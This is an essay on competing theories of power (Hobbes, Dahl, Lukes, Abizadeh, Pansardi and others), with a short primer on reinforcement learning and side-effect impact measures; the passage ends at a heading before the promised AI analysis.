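# Power as effecting outcomes or as affecting people, and which of the two AI impact measures assume

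## Two answers to the question of what power is

Social and political theorists have disagreed for centuries about what it means for people, groups and institutions to have power. One tradition defines power as the capacity to bring about outcomes. Another defines it as a relation in which one person makes a difference to another. Mostly the same people are powerful under both definitions. A judge who can send a defendant to prison, for example, can bring about an outcome and also makes a large difference to another person. The definitions give different results for people who get what they want without affecting anyone else, and for people who upset many others but get nothing they want. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) face the same choice when they write a formula for how much an AI system affects its surroundings. They have to decide whether to measure what the system is able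 to achieve or what happens to other people because of it.

### Power as the capacity to get outcomes

The outcome tradition usually starts from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who in *Leviathan* (1651) defines a man's power as his "present means" to "obtain some future apparent good". The good need only seem good to him, so the means to get something harmful also count as power. Hobbes counts strength, prudence and eloquence as natural powers, and riches, reputation, friends and good luck as instrumental powers, which serve to acquire more power. He treats other people as means, so having servants or friends is power because they are "strengths united", but a strong man with neither still has some power.

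Peter Morriss gave the tradition its standard modern form, in which power is the capacity "to effect outcomes", meaning states of affairs. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, treats Morriss's definition as the paradigm of the tradition. It drops Hobbes's reference to a good, so a woman who is able to burn down her own house has that capacity even if she has no wish to use it. Theorists call this kind of capacity power-to.

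### Power as a relation between people

Hobbes had defined power quite differently in the *Elements of Law* (1640), eleven years before *Leviathan*. There he observes that one man's power hinders the effects of another's, and concludes that power is "the excess of the power of one above that of another". Equal powers that oppose each other cancel out. If two equally strong people pull on opposite ends of a rope, neither has any power on this definition, while both have plenty on the later one. Abizadeh finds it ironic that both traditions can claim Hobbes. The early passage does not quite fit the tradition that defines power as affecting people, though, because Hobbes starts from each person's own faculties of body and mind and then compares them, which is different from describing what one person does to another.

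In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl says that A has power over B to the extent that A "can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". He imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all the drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but most people would think him mentally ill if he claimed to have power over them, since they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who orders traffic to turn where it would ordinarily go straight ahead has a much better claim to such power.

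He also turned this into a number. Where x is what B might do and w is A's move, the amount of power is

M = P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w).

In Dahl's example, a student named Jones has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request does not change that chance, so M is 0 and Dahl has no power over Jones by that means. A threat to fail him raises the chance to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98.

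M can also be negative. Suppose a son would otherwise stay home, but goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn. Dahl says the father has "negative power" over him, and he suspects that the Legion of Decency, a Catholic body that condemned films, sometimes had this power over moviegoers. He admits that people do not ordinarily call this power, but he includes it anyway and says that his measure does not depend on what A intends.

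Dahl's definition later became famous, but he restricts it to people rather casually. He grants that in common speech one can also have power over objects, and leaves them out because people alone give him enough to study.

The third classic statement is by Steven Lukes, in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). Behind all talk of power, Lukes argues, lies the notion that A in some way affects B. Since everyone affects everyone else all the time, a theorist has to add what makes some of this affecting significant, and Lukes adds interests: for A to exercise power over B is for A to affect B in a way that goes against B's interests. Co-operation between people whose interests do not conflict counts as influence at most. B need not object, or even notice. As a model of how to look for power where nobody is openly fighting, Lukes offers Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring, equally polluted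 cities in Indiana. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, took action to clear its air in 1949. Gary, a one-company town under U.S. Steel, waited until 1962. (By the 2005 edition Lukes was calling his own definition a mistake, partly because people can be powerful by serving the interests of others.)

Theorists call this second kind "power-over". Hanna Pitkin, quoted in Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power pt 2* (2013), argues that "power over" and "power to" express different ideas. One man's power over another is relational, but his power to accomplish something by himself "is not relational at all". Theorists on each side tend to claim that the other side's idea is a special case of their own.

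Lukes insisted on power-over in 1974 because, he argued, treating power as merely an ability obscures the fact that people exercise it over people, and neglects the question of how some secure the compliance of others. Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, replies that the "can" in Dahl's definition already means "has the power to", which makes the definition circular, and that power over someone is no power at all unless it is a power to do or obtain something. Parietti makes the charge of circularity against most definitions in the literature, so it does not by itself favour the outcome tradition. The second objection has had more success. Parietti notes that Lukes later accepted that power-to comes first, though he remained more interested in power-over.

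### To effect and to affect

Two English verbs that sound almost alike mark much of the difference. Take one strike and two sentences about it:

*The bus drivers affected thousands of commuters.*

*The bus drivers effected a rise in their pay.*

The first sentence is true even if the drivers never thought about the commuters, and it would be true even if the strike had failed. The second is true only if the drivers accomplished something. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, uses the verbs this way. To affect what happens is to cause some difference in it, and to effect something is to accomplish a preference, intention, objective or plan. He acknowledges that he is stipulating these meanings, and many good writers use the verbs more loosely.

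Morriss also points out that the verbs take different objects. One can affect a person but cannot effect one. One can effect a state of affairs that does not exist yet, but can affect only what already exists. A writer who moves from "effect" to "affect" can therefore easily change both how much the agent has to achieve and what the object of the action is. Nelson Polsby, an ally of Dahl's whom Lukes quotes at length, shows how loosely the terms can be used. He defines power as the capacity to do something "affecting another actor" that changes the probable pattern of future events. Shortly afterwards he writes of actors' "capacities to affect outcomes", using the weaker verb for outcomes as well as people.

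### Two questions that the debate runs together

One question is whether an agent must be able to secure an outcome to have power, or whether making any difference is enough. Another is whether that difference must affect a person. It helps to ask these separately, since the answer to one doesn't settle the other. Together they allow four combinations.

| Must the agent be able to secure an outcome? | Must it fall on a person? | An example that then counts as power |
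|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A policeman can turn the traffic left by ordering it left |
| Yes | No | A woman living alone in the woods can dam a stream |
| No, any difference will do | Yes | A man's car breaks down in a tunnel and three hundred strangers are late for work |
| No, any difference will do | No | A walker crushes a rare moss without noticing |

The policeman meets all of these standards, because anyone who meets the strictest also meets the rest. He is a good illustration of power, but his case can't help us choose between the standards. Only cases that meet some standards and fail others can do that, such as the broken-down car, which has a large effect on people that the driver didn't want.

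Hobbes, in *Leviathan*, and Morriss would count the woman and her stream as a case of power, though whether hers is *social* power is a further dispute. Lukes in 1974 would count the car in the tunnel, as long as the delay harms the strangers' interests. He separates an "effective" exercise of power, in which A changes what B does, from a "successful" one, in which B does what A wished, and he requires only that A has affected B. Dahl is harder to place. "Can get B to do something" seems to fit the policeman, but M also counts the father whose son goes swimming, and that father has secured nothing. Rainer Forst, a more recent relational theorist, requires both an effect on a person and a secured outcome. According to *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, Forst asks that A motivate B to think or act differently and that the change match A's intentions, so that it is not "just a side effect".

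Few social theorists favor the conception of power in the bottom row. It is close to what metaphysicians mean when they say that acid has the power to dissolve zinc, a sense that Abizadeh (2025) calls "entity power" and sets aside. But it is a natural place to start for an engineer who wants to know how much change a machine has caused, and does not yet care whether the machine was pursuing that change or whom it affected.

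Every later case, human or artificial, has to answer the same two questions.

### The reinforcement learning that the AI cases need

The AI cases come mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns it the most reward. A small example introduces the vocabulary. A delivery robot is in a corridor, three steps from the shelf it has to reach. A potted plant stands in the way, but there is a clear lane to one side, and going round takes five steps.

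A *state* describes the whole situation at one moment, here where the robot is and whether the plant is upright. An *action* is a move the robot can make in that state, such as stepping forward, stepping sideways, or staying put. A *reward* is a number the designer assigns to what happens. In this example, the robot gets 1 for reaching the shelf and 0 for everything else, and the reward shrinks by a tenth with each step of delay, so the robot gets more for arriving sooner.

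The value of an action in a state, which researchers write as Q, is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible from then on:

Q(state, action) = expected value of (reward now + 0.9 × next reward + 0.9² × the one after + …).

If the robot steps straight ahead, it reaches the shelf on its third move, and the value is 0.9² = 0.81. If it steps aside, it reaches the shelf on its fifth move at the earliest, and the value is at most 0.9⁴, about 0.66. Going straight ahead has the higher value, so the robot goes through the plant.

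Designers usually add an action that does nothing. In the corridor its value is 0.9³, about 0.73, because the robot loses one move and can then go through the plant as before. That is higher than the value of taking the first step of the considerate route. The action is mainly useful as a baseline, because the obvious way to measure how much difference another action made is to compare it with what would have happened if the robot had stood still.

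The robot's learning worked correctly. It got its reward by the quickest route, but the designer had forgotten the plant. Changes like this, which are not part of the task and which the reward leaves out, are called side effects. The designer could subtract reward for toppled plants, but the next corridor may have wet paint or a sleeping dog in it, and nobody can list in advance everything a robot should leave alone. So some researchers have looked for one general penalty on how much an AI system changes things, whatever those things are. A formula that calculates such a penalty is called an impact measure.

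Q also depends on the reward. Suppose the same robot, in the same corridor, gets its reward for watering an upright plant and cannot stand a fallen one back up. The same step forward from the same state now has a value of zero.

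## The robbed almsgiver and the refused leader: affecting people without having power

The driver whose car broke down in the tunnel only sat there, so few people will be inclined to say that he had power over the three hundred strangers. Two other cases are harder for the definitions, because someone acts deliberately and the act changes what other people do. In Peter Morriss's case, a man takes out his wallet to give alms, and a thief who sees it robs him. The thief would have left him alone if he had kept the wallet in his pocket. In a case from the political theorist Terence Ball, a woman who hopes to lead a group commands its members to march, and they loudly refuse.

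Abizadeh's 2025 article, which distinguishes effecting from affecting, presents the two cases together. The almsgiver helped to cause the robbery. The leader caused the refusal even more clearly, because the group could not have refused an order she hadn't given. Yet it would be odd to say that he had exercised power over the thief, who had the power in that encounter if anyone did, or that she had exercised power over the group.

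### Putting the definitions to the two cases

Dahl's formula wrongly gives the almsgiver power over the thief. Let x be the thief robbing him and w be his taking out the wallet. In Morriss's story the thief does nothing if the wallet stays in the pocket, so the probability that Dahl subtracts, that of x without w, is 0. If the thief robs nine in ten of the people who show him a wallet, M is 0.9, close to the 0.98 that Dahl gets for threatening to fail Jones. It makes no difference that the almsgiver didn't mean to be robbed, because Dahl's measure ignores A's intentions.

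For the would-be leader, the value of M depends on which behaviour x stands for. If x is marching, M is 0, because nobody marches whether she gives the order or not. If x is loudly refusing to march, M is 1. This refusal counts because Dahl requires only that B do "something" he would not otherwise do. The same problem arises with the father whose son goes swimming. Dahl takes x to be staying at home, which gives the father negative power, but if x is swimming, the father's power is positive. In both cases it is sensible to let x be the behaviour that A asked for, but the measure then depends on what A wants, which Dahl meant to avoid.

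Lukes (2005), in *Power*, notes that a little later in the same article Dahl describes his idea again, this time as a "successful attempt" by A to get someone to do what he would not otherwise do. Lukes is interested in the shift from having power to exercising it, but the second wording is also better because it requires A to be trying to get something. The almsgiver was not attempting anything with regard to the thief, and the woman's attempt failed, so neither counts as an exercise of power. The wording may rule out too much, though, since it also excludes every effect on people that A never tried to have.

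Abizadeh objects to a different part of Dahl's definition, the words "would not otherwise do", which he finds too strict. He imagines three assassins pushing a car over a cliff with a victim tied up in the boot. Any two of them could have done it, so the victim would still have died if one had stayed at home. The same problem arises in Dahl's terms if three creditors threaten a debtor who will give in to any two of them. M is 0 for each creditor, although the debtor has plainly given in, so Dahl's formula denies power to the creditors while giving it to the almsgiver. Abizadeh prefers to count an act as a cause if it is a necessary member of some set of acts that together are enough. Each assassin's push meets this test, because it is necessary to a pair of pushes that is enough to move the car.

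The 1974 definition, on which A exercises power over B by affecting B against B's interests, does better with the two stories as told but fails if either is changed slightly. As told, the thief gains a wallet, which is in his interest, and the group loses nothing by refusing to march. But suppose a camera films the robbery and the thief goes to prison for five years. By taking out his wallet, the almsgiver has then affected the thief against his interests, and so on this definition has exercised power over him. Or suppose the shouting brings the police, who arrest everyone who shouted. On this definition, the woman whom nobody obeyed has then exercised power over all of them. The definition depends on how things turned out for B, but the reason to deny that the almsgiver and the would-be leader had power is how things turned out for *them*.

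Lukes has another way to exclude such cases. He says that A can exercise power without knowing what A's act will do to B, provided that A could have found out. A drug company that sells a dangerous medicine exercises power over the public even if its scientists and managers don't know of the danger, because they could have found out. Cigarette companies did not exercise this power before anyone supposed that smoking might be harmful. Where the knowledge was not available, talk of an exercise of power "appears to lose all its point". This condition probably excludes the almsgiver, who could hardly have known about the camera, but it doesn't exclude the woman if anyone with sense would have expected the police.

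### What Lukes gave up in 2005

The second edition reprints the 1974 essay almost unaltered and then criticises it. Lukes writes in the introduction that "It was a mistake to define power" in this way, and later calls the definition "entirely unsatisfactory in several respects". He had defined only the exercise of power, which is a capacity its holder may never need to use. He had considered only power over others and treated all of it as domination, although teachers and parents often use such power to make people more capable. He had assumed that each person has a single set of interests, when everybody has several that conflict. He had also considered only power between one A and one B at a time.

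Lukes now defines power by agents' capacity to produce significant effects, which may mean "furthering their own interests and/or affecting the interests of others", for good or ill. Under this definition, someone can have power by furthering only her own interests or by affecting only other people's. He also now calls power-over a sub-species of power-to. He has moved a long way towards the outcome tradition, but he still counts affecting others as a second route to power, even when A does not welcome the effects.

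Lukes's later definition handles the almsgiver worse than his 1974 one, which excluded the almsgiver because he did the thief good. Good effects now count too, so he has the ability to enrich thieves by taking out his wallet. That isn't absurd as a claim about what he is able to do, and Abizadeh makes much the same claim. But the definition doesn't distinguish a man who uses this ability from one who merely suffers the results. Lukes comes close to drawing this distinction when he grants that unintended consequences which frustrate an agent's intentions may be a sign that the agent lacks power over events, but he mentions this only in passing and doesn't build it into the definition.

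One way to get from "A affects B" to power is to require that the effect be significant, as Lukes did in 1974, citing White's *The Problem of Power* (1972). White uses "affecting" in "the widest possible sense", which covers almost anything one person does to another, so he has to consider which effects are significant. A note in the article gives the example of doodling on paper, which is hardly a significant effect unless the paper is a will. Requiring significance doesn't solve the almsgiver case, however, because a robbery is significant to everyone involved.

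White also quotes the philosopher H. H. Price, who says that anyone who defines knowledge in terms of correct belief must add something about the grounds of the belief. Someone who correctly guesses the winner of a race has a correct belief but no knowledge. Similarly, the almsgiver has an effect but no power, and the disagreement is again over what to add to the definition. Lukes at first added the condition that B is harmed, while Abizadeh adds a condition about A.

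### Wanting it, doing it, and doing it because one wants it

Abizadeh holds that an agent's power is, at its core, the capacity to obtain what the agent might want. From this he derives his welcome test, which has a backward-looking and a forward-looking form. After the event, he asks whether the agent favoured the outcome. The almsgiver did not favour the robbery and the leader did not favour the refusal, so neither exercised power to bring about that outcome, however much they contributed to it.

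Before the event, Abizadeh asks whether the outcome *would* obtain if the agent were to favour it. By this test, the almsgiver has the power to get himself robbed, because with a thief watching he would only have to take out his wallet if he wanted to lose it. He has this power even though he would never wish to use it. Abizadeh then replaces the almsgiver with an undercover police officer who wants to catch a known mugger. The officer shows the same wallet in the same place, and the mugger robs him. The officer has exercised power to get the mugger to rob him. The mugger has also exercised power, since he wanted a wallet and got one, and two people can effect the same event. Ball's case could be changed in the same way. If a union organiser gives a ridiculous order so that timid workers will find their voices in refusing it, their refusal is the outcome she wanted.

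*A Broad Definition of Agential Power* similarly defines an agent's power with respect to an outcome as the extent to which the agent can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. Both the almsgiver and the officer could determine whether a robbery took place, at least if they knew who was watching, but only the officer did so voluntarily.

Wanting an outcome and getting it is not enough. Anyone who favours tomorrow's sunrise will get it, and so passes the welcome test both before and after the event. Abizadeh therefore adds two conditions for the power that people exercise by acting. The intentional action test requires the outcome to come about through something the agent intentionally does. He also recognises a kind of power that works without action, which does not have to pass this test. The linkage test requires the agent's favouring the outcome to help explain the intention on which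 the agent acts. The two conditions matter in the case of a man who has insured his wallet for more than it is worth and would be glad to lose it.

| Who shows the wallet | Does he favour the robbery? | Does it come about through his intentional act? | Does he act because he favours it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The almsgiver | No | Yes | No |
| The insured man, when the wind blows his coat open | Yes | No | No |
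| The insured man, taking out the wallet for a beggar with no thought of the insurance | Yes | Yes | No |
| The undercover officer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the officer exercises power, while the insured man is just lucky twice. Without the linkage test, a man who gives alms and happens to profit from it would also count as exercising power.

Abizadeh thinks Bertrand Russell's definition of power as "the production of intended effects", which many later theorists have followed, is too narrow. His first argument is a story in the style of the Roman playwright Plautus. A household god has arranged things so that whenever a master tries to treat his slave badly he ends up treating her well, and vice versa. At first the master never gets what he wants. Then he notices the pattern, and when he wants to treat her badly he tries to treat her well. His actions now bring about the result he prefers,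 and he takes them because he prefers it, but supposedly he doesn't intend it. This example doesn't seem very strong. Someone who does a kind thing because he knows it will do harm would ordinarily count as intending the harm indirectly. The better argument comes from people who really do intend something else.

### People harmed by what nobody intended

It is easy to accept that the almsgiver has no power, but much harder to accept that a strong person exercises no power over the people his actions harm, just because he was aiming at something else. This is the best argument against outcome-based definitions of power.

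Abizadeh's own example of a film mogul shows the problem. The mogul uses his hold over women's careers to coerce those who want parts in his films into sex. Women in the industry learn what he is willing to do, come to fear him, and defer to his artistic judgements on set. After years of getting away with it, he goes to prison. He intended neither the deference nor the prison sentence, which were both side effects of his crimes. If people exercise power only over what they intend, he exercised power over neither. But the women who kept quiet about a bad scene seem to have been subject to his power, whereas nobody would say that he used his power to put himself in prison.

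His devout tyrant raises the difficulty in a purer form. This ruler cares only about carrying out his religious adviser's directives. His subjects' well-being depends entirely on what he does, but he is indifferent to them and does not have them in mind when he acts, so all their suffering is a by-product.

Theorists who start from affecting people can argue that a subject can know she is at a tyrant's mercy without knowing what he wants. If two tyrants issued the same decrees with the same results, and only one enjoyed the results, it would be strange to call him more powerful. Lukes adds more ordinary cases. A company that raises its prices or decides where to invest opens and closes opportunities for people its managers will never hear of, and creditors have power over debtors. Intentional actions always have unintended consequences, and Lukes finds it implausible to deny that some of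 these manifest the power of the people who act. He also has a practical reason. People look for the powerful to find out who is responsible, and not having thought of the people affected is a poor excuse for someone who should have.

### Favouring the package

Abizadeh accepts most of these examples as cases of power and argues that his tests already cover them. In the mogul's case, he loosens the link between preference and action. The mogul did not coerce women *in order to* have a deferential set, but he liked having one, which was an instance of a more general preference for subordinating women that also helps to explain the coercion. So the mogul effected the deference, though he did not intend it. He had no preference of any kind for going to prison, and that outcome fails the welcome test.

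The tyrant has to be treated differently, because he has no preferences about his subjects. Abizadeh starts with a prime minister who acts in very uncertain circumstances and can't reliably predict the results. She may be following a habit, a rule of thumb or her sense of proper procedure. She intends none of the particular results, and to make the case as hard as possible, Abizadeh supposes that she doesn't prefer any of them to the others. It would still be absurd to conclude that her high office gives her no power to bring anything about.

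He answers that she wants whatever happens to happen through her decision, which he calls favouring her own "power efficacy". She therefore favours a package of her own act, its having an effect, and the results, whatever they turn out to be. Because favouring this package explains why she acts, the package passes the linkage test, and so does each result as part of it. The devout tyrant likewise favours his own actions and their having an effect, so he exercises immense power over the subjects he ignores. The same reasoning applies to the industrialists who like to disrupt things just to see what happens.

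A package can also contain things that the agent regrets. Abizadeh mentions a lieutenant whose subordinates gradually adopt his outlook. The lieutenant regrets this because he would like advice from people who see things differently. But he favours having an effect on them, and on the whole he favours what his actions bring about, so the effect he regrets may also be part of the power he exercises.

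Abizadeh's account is harder to apply to the comfortable classes. He says that members of the upper classes exercise power when their actions foreseeably help to keep poorer people in misery, even if they would prefer to avoid this, as long as other considerations outweigh their reluctance. His own summary of the linkage test requires more. The agent must favour both the package and her own efficacy in producing it, and this attitude must explain what she does. A prime minister very likely does care that things happen through her, but someone who buys a cheap shirt has no wish to cause the seamstress's low wages, and would buy it just the same if someone else were entirely responsible for them.

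Abizadeh can't simply drop the efficacy requirement, because a slightly different almsgiver would then count as exercising power. Suppose a very charitable man sees the thief and is sure the thief will rob him, but gives anyway. He regrets the robbery but thinks the beggar's dinner is worth it. If foresight and outweighed regret were enough, he would have exercised power to bring about his own robbery, when he seems only to have put up with it. Abizadeh therefore has to either keep the requirement, which excludes both the charitable man and many comfortable people whose only contribution is to live as their neighbours do, or relax it and include both.

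It seems better to keep the condition that people exercise power only if they want their decisions to take effect. A factory owner who fixes wages would still exercise power over the people who have to live on them, because he wants his decision to take effect. A shopper affects the same people but would not exercise power over them. Excluding the shopper is a loss only if one thinks that every contribution to someone's misery must be an exercise of power, and such contributions can be criticised in other ways.

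### Pure accident, and the families who moved away

The two tyrants can be compared more simply, without packages. To judge power in advance, Abizadeh asks only what would happen if the agent favoured something. If either tyrant wanted his subjects to starve, they would starve, so the two *have* the same power over them, whatever each tyrant enjoys. This seems to explain much of the intuition that the subjects are at the ruler's mercy.

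We can test this by removing the capacity and keeping the effects. Suppose a hermit lives above a village and his snoring sets off avalanches. He affects the villagers' lives more than most governments do, but he does not rule them. If he finds out and learns to choose where he sleeps, he can use the threat of avalanches to demand bread. Until then, he is in the same position as the driver in the tunnel. Despite their different definitions, Lukes and Abizadeh would both excuse the hermit, Lukes because he could not have known about the avalanches, and Abizadeh because he neither favoured them nor caused them by an intentional act. They could still disagree about the careless drug company. Lukes counts the harm as an exercise of its power because the company could have found out about it. Abizadeh's tests require the company to favour a package that includes the harm, and a company that only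 wanted to sell a working medicine does not obviously do so.

A last group of cases divides even people who agree that power needn't involve intention. In *Nobody to Shoot?*, the political theorists Hayward and Lukes argue over housing in the older cities of the United States. During the twentieth century, industry left these cities and middle-class white families moved to suburbs that offered good public services for relatively low taxes. The cities' tax base shrank just as large numbers of African Americans were arriving from the rural South and needed affordable homes. Nobody coordinated any of this. Lukes accepts that a landlord who discriminates has power over would-be tenants, and so does an official who could do something about the shortage and doesn't, even if she never notices the problem. But to the extent that the harm came from many people separately pursuing their own interests,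 he thinks we should explain it by social structure rather than power.

Clarissa Hayward agrees that most people would not hold a family morally responsible for the harm that followed when it moved to the suburbs. But she thinks the harm still belongs to the study of power, because it came from human choices that people can change, such as letting each municipality control its own land and spend its taxes on its own residents. If theorists of power study only what identifiable culprits do, she argues, they will miss constraints on people's freedom that are just as unequal and just as open to remedy. Lukes replies that one can attend to those constraints without calling them power, and that blurring the difference helps officials who would like to "blame the system". He gives the example of New Orleans two years after Hurricane Katrina, when rents had nearly doubled. The federal emergency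 agency was closing its trailer camps for the hurricane's victims, and its spokesman said that finding somewhere suitable to live was the individual's responsibility.

Abizadeh's tests fairly clearly count each family as effecting its own move but not the city's decline. No family favoured the decline or moved in order to bring it about, and before the moves, no single family could have produced or prevented it. The suburban official who forbids the building of flats differs because flats might well go up if she wanted them to. How likely that is depends on the voters. Hayward points out that the official answers to the residents who elected her, and they do not include the people who would need to rent a flat to live there. Lukes accepts this as a limit on her power.

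## The lifter of boulders: power that affects nobody

A man lives alone on an island that nobody visits. A boulder lies where he wants to plant potatoes, so he uses his strength to carry it down to the beach. Like the undercover officer who let the mugger see his wallet, he intentionally brought about an outcome because he wanted it, but he made no difference to anybody else.

This is a plain case of power in the outcome tradition. Hobbes lists strength among the natural powers, and Morriss defines power as the capacity "to effect outcomes," which requires no second person. The man had this power before he touched the boulder, and he would have had it even if he had planted his potatoes elsewhere. Theorists who define power by its effect on people can either deny that he has power or grant it and say that it is irrelevant to political theory.

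### Denying that it is power

On Forst's account, someone who lifts boulders alone on an island has no power, because power requires that A motivate B to think or act differently. *Is Power Noumenal in Nature* quotes him as calling the effect of power "noumenal", which means that A changes the reasons that motivate B. A boulder has no reasons, and there is nobody else on the island whose reasons the lifter could change.

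Someone who takes this line does not have to call the islander weak. They can say he has strength or ability, and keep the word "power" for something else. If that were all, the dispute would be about vocabulary.

But suppose a storm throws a sailor onto the beach and the boulder rolls onto her leg. The man can free her or leave her there, so she is at his mercy. An outcome theorist will point out that the man himself has not changed, and that his power to lift the boulder has merely begun to matter to someone. On the person-centred view, he has gained a power because her situation changed, even though he did nothing.

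A man becomes an uncle when his sister has a child, even if he is asleep at the time, and the lifter could gain power over the sailor in the same way, without any change in himself. But we have to mention that he can lift the boulder to explain why she is at his mercy, while we can explain why he can lift it without mentioning her. This seems a good reason to count the ability he already had as power too.

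Forst's definition also has trouble with the sailor herself. If the man walks away, he hasn't motivated her to do anything. If he lifts the boulder without a word, she gets up because her leg is free, and he has given her no new reason to. Yet few people in her position would doubt that he had power.

### Granting the power and setting it aside

Dahl gave the other, more modest reply when he left power over objects out of his study. On this view the islander has power, but nobody needs to worry about how he uses it, who gave it to him or whether he should have it.

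How good this reply is depends on what we want the concept of power for. Abizadeh takes from Morriss a list of three purposes: working out how to get what we want, deciding whom to hold responsible, and judging how good a society's arrangements are. The islander's strength has a lot to do with getting what he wants but little to do with responsibility, at least until the sailor arrives. For the third purpose, imagine two countries in which nobody controls anyone else. In the first, most families can grow enough food and mend their own roofs. In the second, they can do neither, because the soil is poor and nobody has learned how. A theorist who recorded only power over people would find no difference between the two countries, though most of us would say that the second population is far less powerful.

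One of Abizadeh's cases separates effecting from affecting even further. A farmer owns a rainmaking machine that works on dry days but does nothing on days when it would rain anyway. She needs rain today and plans to run the machine if none falls. It rains, so she leaves the machine idle. She has not affected any person or cloud, but Abizadeh says that she has effected the rain without causing it, because she acted on a conditional intention that ensured it.

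That morning, she could count on water for her crops, while a neighbour without a machine could only hope for it. The rain then saved her the trouble, but it fell equally on both fields, so anyone who looks only at the differences the two women made will miss that one of them had more power.

### Does anybody lift a boulder alone?

Hardly anyone lives in isolation, and the political theorist Pamela Pansardi argues that this matters to the concept of power. In *Power to and power over* (2012), she writes that power-to refers to social relations, as power-over does. Most theorists instead agree with Pitkin that only power-over is relational, and treat power-to as a disposition to succeed if one tries. On Pansardi's account, the two expressions describe the same social facts and pick out two aspects of one concept of social power.

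Her point is clearer if the boulder is in a village. Whether a man can move it then depends on his strength and also on other people, such as the owner of the field, who may call the police. Abizadeh says much the same in passing. In a social context, he writes, people have the power to lift boulders partly because others are not disposed to stop them, and he gives the property regime as one reason why others hold back.

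Morriss had already distinguished a person's *ability*, which is what she could bring about if certain conditions held, from her *ableness*, which is only what she can bring about in the conditions that actually hold. A strong man in a prison cell has the ability to lift boulders but not the ableness. Pansardi proposes dropping the word "ableness" because she thinks it matches her own definition of power exactly.

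She also argues from Keith Dowding, a political scientist who distinguishes "outcome power" from "social power". Following Brian Barry, Dowding calls it luck when people get what they want without trying. He measures power by the probability that an agent who acts gets what she wants, across all the possible worlds that differ from ours only in other people's preferences. Pansardi replies that if other people's preferences matter in this way, we are measuring the agent's capacity to override them, and outcome power turns out to be social power.

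This works fairly well in the village, where we can imagine neighbours who want the boulder to stay and ask whether the man would still move it. On the island there is nobody else whose preferences we could vary. Dowding's measure still applies there, but the result depends only on whether the man is strong enough. So the measure takes account of other people when they are present, but it does not require them.

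*Conversation analysis and power* quotes Pansardi as writing that power-to and power-over "refer to the same social facts". She says both consist in changing someone else's incentives and obtaining a particular outcome, and she applies this even to things a person can do by herself.

In *A response to Pamela Pansardi*, Morriss (2012) accepts that people depend on one another as much as Pansardi says, and he thinks this is important. But he considers it a substantive point about how human beings live, not a conceptual point about what power is. Similarly, every human power depends on oxygen, but nobody concludes that "power" means something about breathing.

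Morriss credits the novelist Adrian Mitchell with seeing the substantive point earlier. In Mitchell's *Man Friday* (1975), Friday goes home and tells his tribe what he has heard from Robinson Crusoe, that people in England pay others for a place to live even though the country is cold. The tribe's doctor asks whether the English are too foolish to build huts. Friday explains that they can't because they don't own the land, which the tribe finds ridiculous. Friday's people and the English mean the same thing by being able to build a hut, and they differ only in what prevents people from building one.

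Morriss also tests the claim about incentives on people who buy cars. A highway robber changes his victim's incentives, because the victim must now hand over his money to stay alive. An ordinary buyer gets a car without changing the seller's incentives. Even a good haggler probably doesn't change them, because a professional seller has a price below which he won't sell. Adding powers up is a further difficulty. If you have enough money for one car, you can buy B's car or C's car but not both. This is easy to describe as a limit on what you can do, but it is much less clear how to describe it as an amount of power over B plus an amount of power over C.

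Pansardi holds to the relational reading as the one that best captures how social and political theorists use the word "power". That may be right, but it is a weaker claim than that power-to and power-over are the same facts. The islander is a counterexample only to the stronger claim. He has an ableness because he can move the boulder in the conditions he lives in, and this involves no social relation. So the word "ableness" covers a case that Pansardi's definition leaves out.

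Five years later, in *Some reflections on the power to/power over debate*, published in the same *Journal of Political Power*, Battegazzorre (2017) called the exchange inconclusive and proposed an intermediate position that draws on both authors. He describes Pansardi as denying the usefulness of the distinction, if not its logical possibility. He notes that Morriss's concept of power-to is broader and includes every instance of power-over, but that "social power", like "love", describes a relation.

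Battegazzorre defines a relation as any state of affairs in which one person stands or acts with respect to another, and one of his examples is "Smith is taller than Jones". The strongest man in a village has a relation of this kind to everybody else in it, whether or not he ever lifts anything. So showing that a power involves relations is not enough to show that it is power over somebody.

His more useful remark is that in every form of power-over, B decides whether to comply, and can refuse and take the consequences. He quotes the French philosopher Bertrand de Jouvenel, who says that the man who moves others to act makes history, but that "the man spoken to" decides whether he will. A boulder cannot refuse, so lifting one clearly differs from ordering a person about. But people also do plenty to each other without giving orders. If someone puts a boulder across a man's path while he sleeps,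 the man is affected even though he has not complied with anything.

### Assistance and resistance

Most theorists on both sides will agree that the islander's power is not *social* power. They then need an account of what makes power social. Abizadeh gave one in 2023:

*Within a social structure c, an agent V is able to effect outcomes O, helped by agents X and in spite of resistance from agents Y.*

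Abizadeh calls this a four-variable term, bounded by the structure c. It includes assistance because he rejects Max Weber's idea that social power is always a capacity to overcome resistance, and he draws on Hannah Arendt's writings. A woman who can't lift a boulder alone has a social power to move it if four friends will help her, even if nobody objects. Abizadeh calls this power-with, and says people can have it through joint intentional action, strategic coordination or non-strategic coordination. The friends who heave together on a count of three are acting jointly. Ramblers who each kick a few stones off a path, without thinking of one another, seem closer to non-strategic coordination.

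He also specifies that X or Y may be empty. The woman with four friends needs no opponents, and a tyrant's bodyguard can break down a door without help.

Kolodny (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, objects that this formula, which was supposed to separate social power from other power, makes all agential power social. The islander shows one way to reach that result. Nobody helps him, so X is empty, and nobody resists him, so Y is empty too. Without those two phrases, the formula describes only a capacity to effect outcomes, which is Morriss's definition of power in general.

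One of Abizadeh's two possible replies is to appeal to the structure c. He says that power is social because it consists in "a relation between agents within a social-structural context", and the islander has no such context. But this reply excludes only people on deserted islands. A man lifting dumbbells in his bedroom lives inside a social structure, so his power to lift them would be as social as a judge's power to pass sentence. Abizadeh's later remark about boulders and property suggests that he might not much mind this result.

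The other solution is to require that X and Y not both be empty. This solves the islander case and, it seems, the dumbbell case, as long as we don't count people as assisting whenever they fail to interfere. If we do, X contains everyone in Montreal and the problem returns. Even if we don't, the amended formula leaves out people who neither help nor resist but are greatly affected.

### Why the revision needs both verbs

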